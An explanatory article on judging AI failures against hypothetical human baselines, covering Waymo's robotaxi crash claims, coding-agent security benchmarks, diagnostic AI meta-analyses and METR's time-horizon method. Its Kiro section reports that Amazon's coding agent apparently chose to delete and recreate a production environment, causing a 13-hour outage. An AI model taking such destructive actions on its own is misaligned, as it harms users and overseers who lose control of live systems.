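# Judging AI failures against what a human would have done: how the comparison is made and how it misleads

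## What it means to compare an AI failure with a hypothetical human

A counterfactual human baseline is an estimate of what a human would have done in the situation an AI system faced. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, diagnostic software misses a disease, or a programming agent (an AI system that writes and runs code on its own) takes down a website, the company that made it may argue that a person would have done no better. Regulators use these estimates too, usually earlier, when deciding whether a machine may take over work that people now do. The reasoning is older than AI. Clinical researchers ask what would have happened to their patients without the drug, and courts judge a driver by asking what a reasonable driver would have done.

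The comparison can be about a single failure (an incident-level claim) or about how often the AI and humans fail per mile, per patient or per task (a rate comparison). Waymo made an incident-level claim in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) when it wrote that a fully attentive human would have hit a child in Santa Monica, California, at about 14 mph, whereas its robotaxi had braked to under 6 mph before hitting the child. The table gives an example of each type for three fields. The medical examples and the programming rate are made up.

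| Field | Incident-level claim | Rate comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | An attentive driver would have hit the child harder. | The robotaxis crash 1.28 times per million miles, human drivers 4.06 times. |
| Medicine | Any radiologist would have missed that tumour on that scan. | The software misses 6 cancers in 100, radiologists miss 9. |
| Programming | An engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. | The agent's changes break the program in 4 tasks out of 100, developers' changes in 5. |

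The crash rates come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The programming claim paraphrases Amazon's response to a February 2026 Financial Times report that its coding agent Kiro had helped cause an outage. According to an anonymous source whose account TechTarget relayed, the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions) and said the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This claim is much weaker than Waymo's, because a person could do nearly anything an agent does with the same permissions, and Amazon gave no estimate of how likely a person was to do so.

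### Why the human has to be imagined

When a child runs into the road, either an AI or a person is driving, and we can't replay the event with the other driver. Statisticians describe this using potential outcomes. For a given case, let Y(AI) be 1 if the case ends in failure with the AI in charge and 0 otherwise, and let Y(H) be the same for a human. The difference the AI made in that case is Y(AI) − Y(H), but we can observe at most one of the two terms. For this reason, *Causal Inference* (2017) treats all of causal inference as a missing-data problem, in which the analyst has to fill in the outcomes that weren't observed.

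Analysts generally cannot determine the effect on a single case, as *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains, but they can hope to estimate the average effect over many. If the machine handles one large group of cases and people handle another just like it, the failure rate in each group is an estimate of what the rate would have been in the other if the machine and the people had swapped groups. A comparison of failure rates is therefore better supported than a claim about a single incident, provided the two groups really are alike.

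An AI and the human it is compared with often don't face the same conditions. An automated vehicle has an operating domain, the roads, places, speeds and weather in which its makers designed it to drive, while human drivers also drive outside those limits. Tests and workplaces also differ in their case mix, the distribution of easy, hard, common and rare cases. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), this is part of the reason headlines comparing machines and people contradict each other, since the result depends strongly on which tasks a benchmark contains and which humans took it.

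Even a sound average doesn't show whether the AI and the human fail on the same cases. Some failures are shared, some are AI-only (the human would have succeeded), and some are human-only (the AI would have succeeded). Both failure rates include the shared failures, so subtracting one rate from the other cancels them and leaves only the difference between AI-only and human-only failures. In the made-up radiology example, the software misses 6 cancers in 100 and radiologists miss 9. Radiologists might have missed the same 6 cancers as the software and 3 more, in which case no patient is worse off with the software. But the same rates could also occur with no overlap between the two sets, and then 6 patients in 100 would have a missed cancer that a radiologist would have caught.

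In these terms, a claim about a single incident places that case in the shared group, where both the AI and the human fail. Waymo's claim also covers severity, because it holds that a human driver would have made contact too, but with more force.

### Four ways to supply the missing result

For driving, engineers can build a reference driver model, a mathematical model of a human driver, and run it in simulation on the scenario that the automated car faced. The modelled driver takes some time to respond, then brakes or swerves as hard as the model allows, and the simulation calculates whether there is still a collision and at what speed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes models of this general kind, which the company calibrated on recordings of real human collisions and near-collisions. Waymo used them to simulate the people around the car, such as how the driver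 behind would brake if the car slowed for a pedestrian. Simulation is the only method that keeps the scene fixed, but its results depend on the assumptions built into the modelled driver. If that driver starts at the automated car's speed, the simulation cannot account for a human who would already have slowed down on the previous street.

A historical rate takes the human's result from existing records, such as police reports, insurance claims or hospital files. Drug researchers call this a historical control and are wary of it. The US drug regulator FDA's guideline *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) accepts earlier patients as a comparison where the course of a disease is predictable, but adds that in most situations it is not. For driving, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety rules for Great Britain,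 notes that safety varies by type of road, that the government's collision statistics may be incomplete, and that some police forces have had problems collecting the data.

Researchers can also recruit test subjects and give them cases similar to the AI's. This is the natural method in medicine and programming, where a scan or a coding task is easy to give to another person. It reproduces the input but leaves out much of the original situation. A radiologist in a study has no queue of patients and may know that nobody's treatment depends on the answer. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) calls for humans to work under the same conditions as the machine, with the same instructions, response format and tools, and proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a study of general ability but not one of reading mammograms. Wei, Paskov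 and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably.

The last method is expert judgement after the event. Hospitals in England use a formal version for their own staff, the "substitution test" in NHS England's *Being fair tool*, which asks whether colleagues with similar training and experience would have done the same thing in that position. Experts can weigh context that a model leaves out, and they don't need a large body of data, but they already know the outcome when they judge. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a Changing Lanes essay on standards for automated driving, warns that if reviewers define reasonable caution only in retrospect, every crash becomes proof that the car should have been more careful.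 The essay argues that pilots and doctors avoid this problem through professional standards that exist before the accident. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks evaluators who fall back on expert judgement to describe how they obtained it and to justify the comparison.

None of these four gives the evaluator a human doing the real job alongside the machine. A concurrent control does, because researchers observe real humans working on the same kind of cases at the same time as the AI system. In a drug trial, researchers draw the treatment and control groups from one population, and preferably assign people at random, so that the groups don't differ in ways that affect the result. A concurrent control still can't show what a human would have done in one particular case, but it gives a much more reliable estimate of how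 humans perform on average.

### The case for comparing machines with people

All systems that drive, diagnose or write software sometimes fail, including automated ones. The Department for Transport calls it unrealistic to expect zero collisions from automated vehicles. A failure therefore proves little by itself. Patients and pedestrians have more reason to care how the machine compares with whatever would otherwise have done the job, which is usually a person who gets tired, looks away or misreads a screen. By the department's figures, human error contributed to 88% of the collisions recorded on British roads in 2020.

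Suppose human drivers in some city cause ten serious injuries a month, and a fleet of automated cars making the same trips would cause six. A regulator who refuses the fleet because six is more than zero is choosing ten injuries over six. The refusal looks cautious because the fleet's six injuries would have made the news, while the extra four are ordinary accidents that nobody traces back to the decision. Comparing the fleet with human drivers shows those four extra injuries. This is the core of the argument for early deployment, which is strong wherever its premises hold.

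Human baselines also help people interpret an AI's scores. A diagnostic program that is right 91% of the time may be impressive or dangerous, depending on how often a competent doctor is right about the same patients. Wei and colleagues criticize how researchers measure human performance, but they consider such baselines vital for anyone interpreting an AI evaluation.

The comparison assumes that the alternative to the AI is a human working alone and that average performance is what matters. Both assumptions need checking each time. The alternative might be a doctor using the software as a second reader, a different program, or the same robotaxi driving more slowly outside schools. As for averages, Changing Lanes accepts that delay harms people but still finds that the argument "risks proving too much", because it would allow any system that beats the average driver, however that system behaved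 around children.

### Three uses, three different humans

People can use the same claim, "a human would have done no better", to excuse a failure, certify a system before release, or set a legal or regulatory threshold.

To excuse an AI failure that has already happened, the comparison needs a human in exactly the machine's position, with the same view and the same few seconds to act. The evidence is the record of that event, such as sensor logs, video and access settings. Even a good excuse may not end the inquiry. Under NHS England's substitution test, a finding that colleagues would have done the same generally turns attention away from the individual, but the inquiry into the wider system continues. Amazon acted similarly after its outage. It said that a manual action could have caused the same issue, but it still made peer review mandatory for access to its production systems.

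An automated car has to be certified before its failures on the road are known. The usual target is what engineers call positive risk balance, meaning that the car is safer than a human-driven one. This compares the car's rate of harm with that of a whole population of drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) advises against using a national fatality figure as the target. A credible target should fit the operating domain, take account of who bears the risk, such as pedestrians, and include injuries and perhaps property damage as well as deaths. A developer could also choose to compare the car only with unimpaired drivers. A car that is not yet on the road has no crash record there, and a small pilot fleet will not produce enough data for a statistically significant answer, so certifiers have to rely on simulation, track tests and limited trials.

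A law that sets a safety threshold by comparison with a human has to describe that human. Several laws and regulations use the careful and competent driver, an idealised person, as the standard for automated vehicles. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to frame its safety principles so that these vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will improve road safety overall. The Department for Transport interprets this as a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk, distracted or merely careless drivers. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved a global regulation with much the same standard in June 2026. The regulation is not yet in force. The notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments allows six months for objections,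 so the regulation can be adopted in late January 2027 at the earliest.

Evidence for a threshold can come from how a car drives, not only from its crash rate. Before the UN vote, the British government proposed explanatory text that would let manufacturers show compliance either against a reference driver or by the car's behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under the second approach, an examiner would check whether the car anticipates hazards and follows traffic rules, much as in a driving test. Liability law could also use a reference driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a proposal to spare an automated vehicle liability if it imitates how a "hypothetical reasonable human driver" reduces risk.

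Evidence gathered for one purpose can mislead when it is used for another. Simulating one crash doesn't show that a whole fleet is safe, and a particular crash may be inexcusable even if the fleet's overall crash rate is low.

### The choices an evaluator makes

Whatever the use, somebody has to make the following decisions, and the early ones limit what the later ones can achieve.

1. State the question: one incident or a rate, and for which use.
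2. Choose the human: an average driver or a careful one, a general practitioner or a specialist.
3. Choose how to supply the human's result: a simulated model, a historical rate, test subjects or expert judgement.
4. Fix the human's conditions, including information, tools, time and, in driving, the speed at the start.
5. Match the cases, so that operating domain and case mix are the same on both sides.
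6. Define a failure and count it by one rule for both. A company may have to report a scrape that a private motorist would never mention.
7. Separate shared, AI-only and human-only failures as far as the data allow, and find out who suffers them.
8. Decide whether the stakes justify a concurrent control in place of the hypothetical human.
9. Decide how large an advantage, and how much certainty about it, is enough to deploy the system, and what later evidence would be enough to withdraw it.

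## Stating the question: why "a human would have failed too" says little about safety

Every case is a shared failure, an AI-only failure, a human-only failure or no failure. The table gives a symbol for the number of cases of each kind. In each symbol, the first digit stands for the AI and the second for the human, and 1 means failure.

| | Human fails | Human succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| AI fails | shared failures, n11 | AI-only failures, n10 |
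| AI succeeds | human-only failures, n01 | no failure, n00 |

"A human would have failed too" places an AI failure in the top left-hand cell. Over many failures, this gives the share that a human would also have had:

excused share = n11 / (n11 + n10)

Whether the AI is safer than the human depends on the relative failure rate, which is the number of AI failures divided by the number of human failures:

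relative failure rate = (n11 + n10) / (n11 + n01)

Only the relative failure rate depends on n01, the number of cases where a human would have failed but the AI did not. Two made-up systems, each with 1,000 cases, show how much the two quantities can differ.

| | Shared | AI-only | Human-only | No failure | Excused share | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 60 | 160 | 740 | 40% | 0.5 |
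| System B | 90 | 10 | 10 | 890 | 90% | 1.0 |

System B fails 100 times, as often as humans would, and its maker can truthfully say that a human would also have failed in 90 of those cases. Replacing humans with System B prevents 10 failures and causes 10 new ones. System A's maker can say this of only 40 of its 100 failures, and will have a harder time defending the system to journalists. But humans would have failed 200 times on the cases System A handles, so replacing them with it prevents 160 failures and causes 60 new ones.

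A high excused share still shows that a system isn't much worse than humans. Shared failures can't outnumber human failures, so if 90% of an AI's failures are shared, it fails at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as often as humans. But the share doesn't show whether the system is equally safe or ten times safer. The limit also holds only if someone has judged all the system's failures, or a fair sample of them, so one excused incident isn't enough to establish it.

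### What the two failure rates leave open

As in the radiology example, the two failure rates don't determine the overlap, but they do limit it. Let p be the AI's failure rate and q the human's. The proportion of cases in which both fail can't be larger than the smaller of the two rates. It also can't be smaller than p + q − 1, because otherwise the cases with at least one failure would add up to more than all the cases there are:

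max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. When failures are rare, p + q is less than 1 and the lower limit is zero, so the overlap can be anywhere from zero to the smaller of the two rates.

TechSpot's crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers show how wide that range is. Over 50 million miles, they amount to 64 robotaxi crashes and about 203 expected human ones. If human drivers would also have had all 64 of the robotaxis' crashes, they would have had about 139 more that the robotaxis avoided. If human drivers would have had none of those 64, the robotaxis avoided all 203 human crashes but had 64 that humans would have avoided. The robotaxis have about 139 fewer crashes in both cases.

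Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived limits for what they call the probability of necessity. This is the probability that a harm would not have happened without some cause, given that both the cause and the harm did occur. If the cause is that the AI was in charge, the probability of necessity is the AI-only share of its failures, or 1 minus the excused share. Their result assumes that the choice between AI and human has nothing to do with how a case would turn out, as in a randomised trial. If RR is the relative failure rate, then:

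AI-only share ≥ 1 − 1/RR

If an AI fails three times as often as humans, then a human would have succeeded in at least two thirds of the cases where the AI failed. For an AI that fails less often than humans, the formula gives a negative number, which sets no lower limit. Tian and Pearl add that courts have often required an RR above 2 before holding a defendant responsible, because the cause was then more likely than not necessary for the harm. They call this threshold conservative because the true probability may be well above the lower limit.

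The limit becomes an exact value if the cause never prevents the harm. That assumption may be reasonable for a toxic chemical. For an AI system, it would mean there are no human-only failures, and so no safety reason to deploy the system. An evaluator has to look at individual cases to learn the excused share.

### Tests built from failures

An inquiry that starts from an AI's failures, such as a crash investigation or a news report, covers only the top row of the table. It misses human-only failures because, with the AI in charge, nothing went wrong. Suppose System A had no human-only failures instead of 160. A review of its 100 failures would still excuse 40 of them, but humans would have failed only 40 times in all, so the system would fail 2.5 times as often as they would.

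Counting all of an AI's output doesn't solve the problem without a matching human count. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, examined 7,703 files that programmers had attributed to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, and found no identifiable vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) in 87.9% of them. The AI tools' failure rate was therefore about 12%, but people writing the same files might have done better or worse.

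A test built from human failures covers only the left-hand column. Every case is in the test because a human failed it, so the AI can't do worse. Suppose System A had 560 AI-only failures instead of 60. It would fail three times as often as humans overall, yet it would still fail only 40 of the 200 cases in the test. The same caution applies when engineers test a reference driver model on reconstructed fatal crashes.

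Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, built a test of this kind for an early version of Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They found 153 places in C and C++ programs where developers had introduced a vulnerability. At each place, they deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, let Copilot continue, and compared its suggestion with both the vulnerable code and the developers' later fix. When the suggestion matched neither, three graduate students judged which version it resembled. Copilot repeated the vulnerability in 51 cases and produced the fix in 39. The other 63 suggestions resembled neither version closely enough to classify.

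Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was "not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities". The study doesn't support this as a comparison of failure rates, because the developers had failed in all 153 cases, so any tool that avoided even one of their mistakes would have beaten them. The unclassified suggestions may also contain the original flaws in another form, in which case Copilot could have repeated them in up to 114 cases. Because automatic detection was unreliable, the researchers didn't look for other vulnerabilities, so even a suggestion that matched the fix could have contained one. The study does show that Copilot doesn't always repeat people's mistakes in the same places.

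### What newer studies of AI-written code count

Several newer benchmarks also start from human mistakes, but their conclusions are much gloomier. They test vibe coding, in which a user describes the software and leaves an agent to write it with little review. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had agents rebuild 186 features that programmers had once implemented with a vulnerability. At best, 12.9% of an agent's solutions both worked and passed the security tests. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 450 tasks derived from 150 real vulnerabilities. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 25.1% of its solutions both working and secure.

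These scores don't show whether agents write more or less secure code than people, because they don't measure how often programmers write vulnerable code in ordinary work. The researchers kept a task only if the original human code worked but failed the security tests, so that code would score zero on both benchmarks. By the reasoning of the Copilot study, Claude Fable 5 beats the human programmers by 25 percentage points, even though the human code was selected because it was vulnerable.

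The benchmarks are better suited to comparing models and finding what they overlook. Wu and colleagues found that agents produced working, secure code in 34% of attempts at tasks involving memory errors, but in under 1% of attempts at those that risked revealing private information. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6-Sol's overall score from 24.7% to 46.2%.

Their security experts also read 120 failed attempts and found that some models, Claude Fable 5 most of all, had reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. In these cases, the AI failed as a human had because it learned the mistake from that human. "A human would have failed too" is true here, but it is a poor excuse because a model can copy one programmer's mistake into thousands of other projects.

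Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SecureVibeBench* that a fair comparison has to put the agent in the exact situation where a human introduced the vulnerability. For 105 tasks in C and C++, they traced each flaw to the change that created it. Zhao and colleagues had started from the version just before the fix, when the flaw was often already old. Chen and colleagues' method matches the human's situation more closely, but it still includes only tasks where the human failed.

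Chen and colleagues did look for some of the AI's own mistakes by scanning its code for flaws other than the original one. The scanner flagged 16 types of weakness, compared with 11 in the original benchmark. In 4.9% of attempts, the agent's code worked and avoided the original vulnerability but contained a newly flagged flaw. This fell to 2.6% when they excluded flaws that the human's code also contained. However, the scanner is not very reliable. About half of the 120 flagged programs they checked by hand were harmless. The scan also can't find cases where a human wrote safe code and the agent didn't, because the benchmark has no tasks of that kind.

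Finding those cases requires choosing tasks without regard to whether humans failed at them. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which compares human and AI code in Python, Java and C, criticizes security benchmarks for typically lacking a matched human baseline. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the AI-generated code, though the models they used are now old.

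Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, scanned the projects of real coding-agent users for vulnerabilities before and after every commit (a saved set of changes). Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, human-only commits 0.12, and commits that people and agents wrote together 0.15. If the vibe-coded and human-only commits had involved the same kind of work, Tian and Pearl's limit would apply, and the ratio of about 3.8 would mean that at least 74% of the vulnerabilities in the vibe-coded commits were AI-only. But users chose which work to give an agent, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

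The comparison also depends on the agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found passwords or other credentials written directly into 3.3% of the code changes proposed by Claude Code, 2.2% of those by humans and 0.5% of those by Codex.

Some figures that look like rates are only shares of the total. In *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), humans account for more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in the sample, but this doesn't show that they introduce more per line than AI does. If humans had written 90% of the code and introduced 75% of the vulnerabilities, the AI would have introduced three times as many per line as the humans.

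### What Amazon's reply about Kiro would need to show

The outage that Amazon blamed on a misconfigured role lasted 13 hours in December 2025 and affected a single service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. The Financial Times made the story public in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which the OECD's incident record, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), dates to 20 February 2026. Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers involved had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

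Amazon told the Financial Times that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". In a post the next day, Amazon said that the "same issue", meaning the misconfigured role, could occur with manual action. That is true, since an engineer can have excessive permissions with or without an AI. But the permissions alone didn't take the service down. According to the newspaper's sources, the outage happened after Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment.

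Gizmodo objected that although a person could have made the same error, no person did. The same is true of every AI failure, so the objection doesn't settle the matter. Amazon still needs to show how likely an engineer in Kiro's place would have been to make the error.

To do so, Amazon would first have to treat the deletion as the failure. It would then have to specify which human it is comparing Kiro with. An engineer working alone with Kiro's permissions might have deleted the environment, but under the usual rules a colleague would have had to approve the change and might well have refused. Finally, Amazon would need to estimate how often such an engineer would choose deletion. AWS could give 20 engineers the original problem in a copy of the system and count how many delete the environment. The excuse would be good if 15 did, but weak if only one did.

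Amazon also told the newspaper that it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This is a rate comparison, but Amazon gave no figures. To support it, Amazon would need to count the changes that agents and engineers made to live systems in similar work, and the outages that followed. Even the number of AI failures is disputed. The Financial Times reported at least two outages, while Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

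Amazon's explanation makes more sense as a guide to prevention. Tighter permissions would stop a bad deletion whether a person or an agent attempted it, which is a good reason to fix them. But that doesn't show whether Kiro is more likely than an engineer to attempt one.

### Judging a failure after the event

A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Perhaps they were, but the employee said this after they had happened, and people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This tendency is called hindsight bias.

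This bias tends to make reviewers overestimate how well a hypothetical human would have done. A reviewer who knows that a deletion led to a 13-hour outage will struggle to imagine a competent engineer choosing to delete anything, even though the deletion may have looked beforehand like a routine way to repair a broken environment. The reviewer may then classify a mistake that humans would also make as one that only an AI would make.

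Knowing the outcome can also support the defence that a human would have failed too. Someone who works backwards from a crash can usually find a chain of events that makes it seem inevitable, so a crash that only the AI would have had can look like one that any driver would have had. Because hindsight can bias the comparison in either direction, an evaluator can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

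It is better for reviewers to read the record up to the moment of the decision and write down what they would do before they learn what happened. The Copilot study took a similar precaution by not telling the graduate students which of the two versions was vulnerable. This protected their judgements from bias, but not the choice of cases.

For Kiro, AWS could mix the December case with a dozen routine repairs, including some in which an engineer safely deleted an environment. The harmless deletions matter because a reviewer who rejects every deletion would have prevented the outage but also blocked those repairs.

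## Choosing which human to compare with

Whether a human would have done better than the AI can depend on which human is meant. The table lists six people an evaluator might have in mind, with the question the evaluator can answer by comparing the AI with each.

| Human | Question |
|---|---|
| The average person (the mean) | Would there be fewer failures in total if the system took over everyone's work? |
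| The median person | Does the system do better than at least half of the people? |
| An attentive, sober person | Could somebody have avoided the failure just by paying attention? |
| A specialist or professional | Does the system do as well as we expect of people who do this work for a living? |
| A person with their normal tools and colleagues | Is the system better than the way people do the work now? |
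| The person whom the system would replace | What will change if this particular hospital, city or company starts using the system? |

The mean and the median also depend on the population. A study could compare the AI with the average adult, the average driver or the average radiologist, and the average adult can't read a mammogram.

### When most drivers are better than average

Suppose 100 people each drive a million miles. Ninety of them have 2 crashes each and the other ten have 22 each, for a total of 400 crashes and a mean of 4. An automated car with 3 crashes per million miles does better than the mean, but 90 of the 100 drivers are safer than the car. Its maker could accurately advertise 25% fewer crashes than the average driver, and a critic could just as accurately reply that it crashes 50% more often than the median driver.

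The mean describes a typical driver poorly, but it is the correct figure for total harm if the automated car replaces everybody, in which case crashes fall from 400 to 300. If only the 90 careful drivers switch, their crashes rise from 180 to 270, and if only the ten dangerous drivers switch, their crashes fall from 220 to 30.

Most real fleets would replace some mixture of the two. If dangerous drivers account for a fraction x of the miles that the car takes over, the human crash rate on those miles is:

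2(1 − x) + 22x = 2 + 20x

This is higher than the car's rate of 3 whenever x is above 5%. On the road as a whole, x is 10%, so the car prevents crashes as long as dangerous drivers are more than half as common among its customers as on the road. It causes extra crashes if nearly all of its customers would otherwise have driven carefully or taken a taxi with a careful driver.

An analyst can't identify the dangerous drivers by looking at who crashed, because crashes are rare. At the higher rate in the example, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year can expect 0.22 crashes a year, so if crashes occur at random, about 80% of the dangerous drivers will have none in a given year. Analysts therefore sort crashes by recorded risk factors, such as alcohol, phone use and age. Changing Lanes points out that the average includes not only drunk and distracted drivers but also seventeen-year-old learners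 and eighty-year-olds who should have stopped driving. The essay puts deaths from impaired and distracted driving in North America at tens of thousands a year.

A death toll shows that dangerous driving matters, but it doesn't show how safe everyone else is. For that, an analyst also needs to know how much of the driving is dangerous. If dangerous driving accounts for a share c of crashes and a share m of miles, the crash rate for the remaining miles is:

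remaining rate = overall rate × (1 − c) / (1 − m)

In the example, the ten dangerous drivers have 55% of the crashes on 10% of the miles. The overall rate is 4, so the rate for the other drivers is 4 × 0.45 / 0.9 = 2. These shares are better measured by trip than by person, because someone who drives home drunk on Saturday may drive safely on Monday.

The same formula shows roughly how skewed human crashes would have to be to account for the advantage of real robotaxis. By TechSpot's figures, human drivers crash about 3.2 times as often as robotaxis. If a tenth of human driving were dangerous, it would have to cause about 72% of all human crashes before the remaining drivers were as safe as the robotaxis. Robotaxis would therefore still be safer than the remaining drivers even with a lot of skew, provided that the two rates count the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road. A lead of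 10% or 20% over the average driver might disappear.

### An attentive driver or a professional one

When Waymo said that a human would have hit the child in Santa Monica harder, it was comparing its car with a fully attentive driver. Changing Lanes explains that this benchmark, which Waymo calls NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on"), is a hypothetical driver who is never distracted or tired. This is a stricter test than a comparison with the average driver, but it mostly concerns what happens once the child is in the road.

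Phil Koopman, who has researched the safety of self-driving cars for decades, prefers to compare with a "careful and competent" driver. The crash happened outside a school in the morning, with double-parked cars, a crossing guard and children on the pavement. As Changing Lanes presents Koopman's argument, a careful driver would have slowed down before any child ran out, because a driver should expect that there. If the robotaxi didn't slow down, it was going faster than a careful human would have been, even though it braked better than an attentive human would have. The comparison with an attentive driver is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the car reacts quickly enough, while the comparison with a careful driver is more useful to parents at the school.

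Changing Lanes is quite sympathetic to going further and comparing robotaxis with professional drivers. Robotaxis carry paying passengers, and people judge a bus driver who hits a student near a school much more severely than an ordinary motorist who does the same. The comparison also fits the question of whom the robotaxi replaces, since it often does a job a taxi driver would have done.

One problem is that professional drivers don't agree with each other. Two good ones may drive quite differently past a row of parked cars, and nobody thinks either is at fault. Another concern in the essay is that if regulators asked a company to justify its car's speed after every serious crash, the explanations would become rules and then grounds for lawsuits. Companies might then keep their cars out of any place where a crash would be hard to explain. In the extreme case, the robotaxis would drive only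 on "wide, empty boulevards after midnight".

Changing Lanes therefore proposes fixed requirements for places where the danger is obvious in advance, such as school zones during operating hours and active construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car perceived and how it responded, and regulators would commit in advance not to treat every bad outcome as proof of fault. This seems sensible, since a regulator who requires cars to slow down outside schools doesn't need to work out what a hypothetical bus driver would have done there.

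### Non-expert and expert physicians

In medicine, the result of a comparison can depend on whether the human is a specialist. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of text-generating AI models, such as GPT-4, on diagnostic tasks. The models gave the right diagnosis 52.1% of the time. Seventeen of the studies also tested physicians, and the table shows the physicians' lead over the models in percentage points.

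| Physicians | Lead over the AI models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All physicians | 9.9 | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 | 4.4 to 27.1 |

A company selling such a model could say that it matches non-expert physicians, and a hospital could say that it is much worse than experts. The hospital's claim has better support. The data are compatible with either the models or the non-experts leading by about 15 points, so "no significant difference" here means that the studies couldn't show which did better, not that the two were equally good.

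The two kinds of physician also mostly saw different cases. Of the 17 studies, eight used only experts, six used only non-experts, and three, all in radiology, used both. The non-expert studies include one in urology with 306 cases and one in emergency medicine with 500, while the expert studies include one in endocrinology with 20. Some of the difference between 0.6 and 15.8 points may therefore come from the cases rather than the physicians' skill. Having experts and non-experts diagnose the same patients would avoid this problem.

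Takita and colleagues rated 63 of the 83 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small or nobody outside the companies knew what data the models were trained on. A model may do well on a published case simply because the case and its answer were in its training data. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with certain results may have been more likely to be published. The results changed little when they limited the analysis to studies at low risk of bias.

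*In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* adds that most of the studies didn't report their prompts (the instructions given to the model) in a standard way. The meta-analysis therefore couldn't separate the effect of a weak model from that of a badly worded question.

The average also combines models that performed differently. GPT-4 did significantly worse than experts, but GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did not. Each of those two was compared with physicians in only one study, so this isn't strong evidence that they matched experts. The review covers studies published up to June 2024, so all these models are now old. Its percentages are a poor guide to what AI can do today, but the problem of choosing which physicians to compare with is the same for newer systems.

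The right physician to compare with is the one who would otherwise see the patient. Takita and colleagues suggest that AI could help in places with few medical resources, where the realistic alternative may be a non-expert or nobody. A hospital with a specialist on duty has no reason to care that a model matches a non-expert. A test of AMIE, a conversational system for diagnosis, compared it with 20 primary care physicians in simulated text consultations. The favourable results that *In the search for the perfect prompt* reports are relevant to a first appointment but not to a referral to a specialist.

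### The contractors behind METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by how long their tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an even chance of completing. For each model, METR fits a curve in which the probability of success falls as the human time t rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

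Here h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If METR replaced its human testers with people who took k times as long on every task, h would also be k times as long, even though the model hadn't changed.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's human testers, called baseliners. Most were outside contractors with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. METR's own employees did the shortest tasks, which take less than a minute, using a web application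 that timed them more precisely.

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times contractors took to complete it successfully. If four people need 2, 2, 4 and 16 hours, the ordinary mean is 6 hours, but the geometric mean is 4 because the slowest time has less influence on it. Completion times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), and for such data the geometric mean estimates the median. METR is therefore comparing AI with roughly the median contractor among those who succeed.

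These times include much more than solving the problem. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Contractors also spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten, such as how to set up a network connection, even though the tasks need little background knowledge.

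### Why it matters that METR drops failed attempts

For the main set of software tasks, METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. Suppose five engineers try a task, two finish it in 2 hours, and three give up after 6. METR would rate this as a 2-hour task, although a client who hired one of the five at random would probably have hired someone who gave up.

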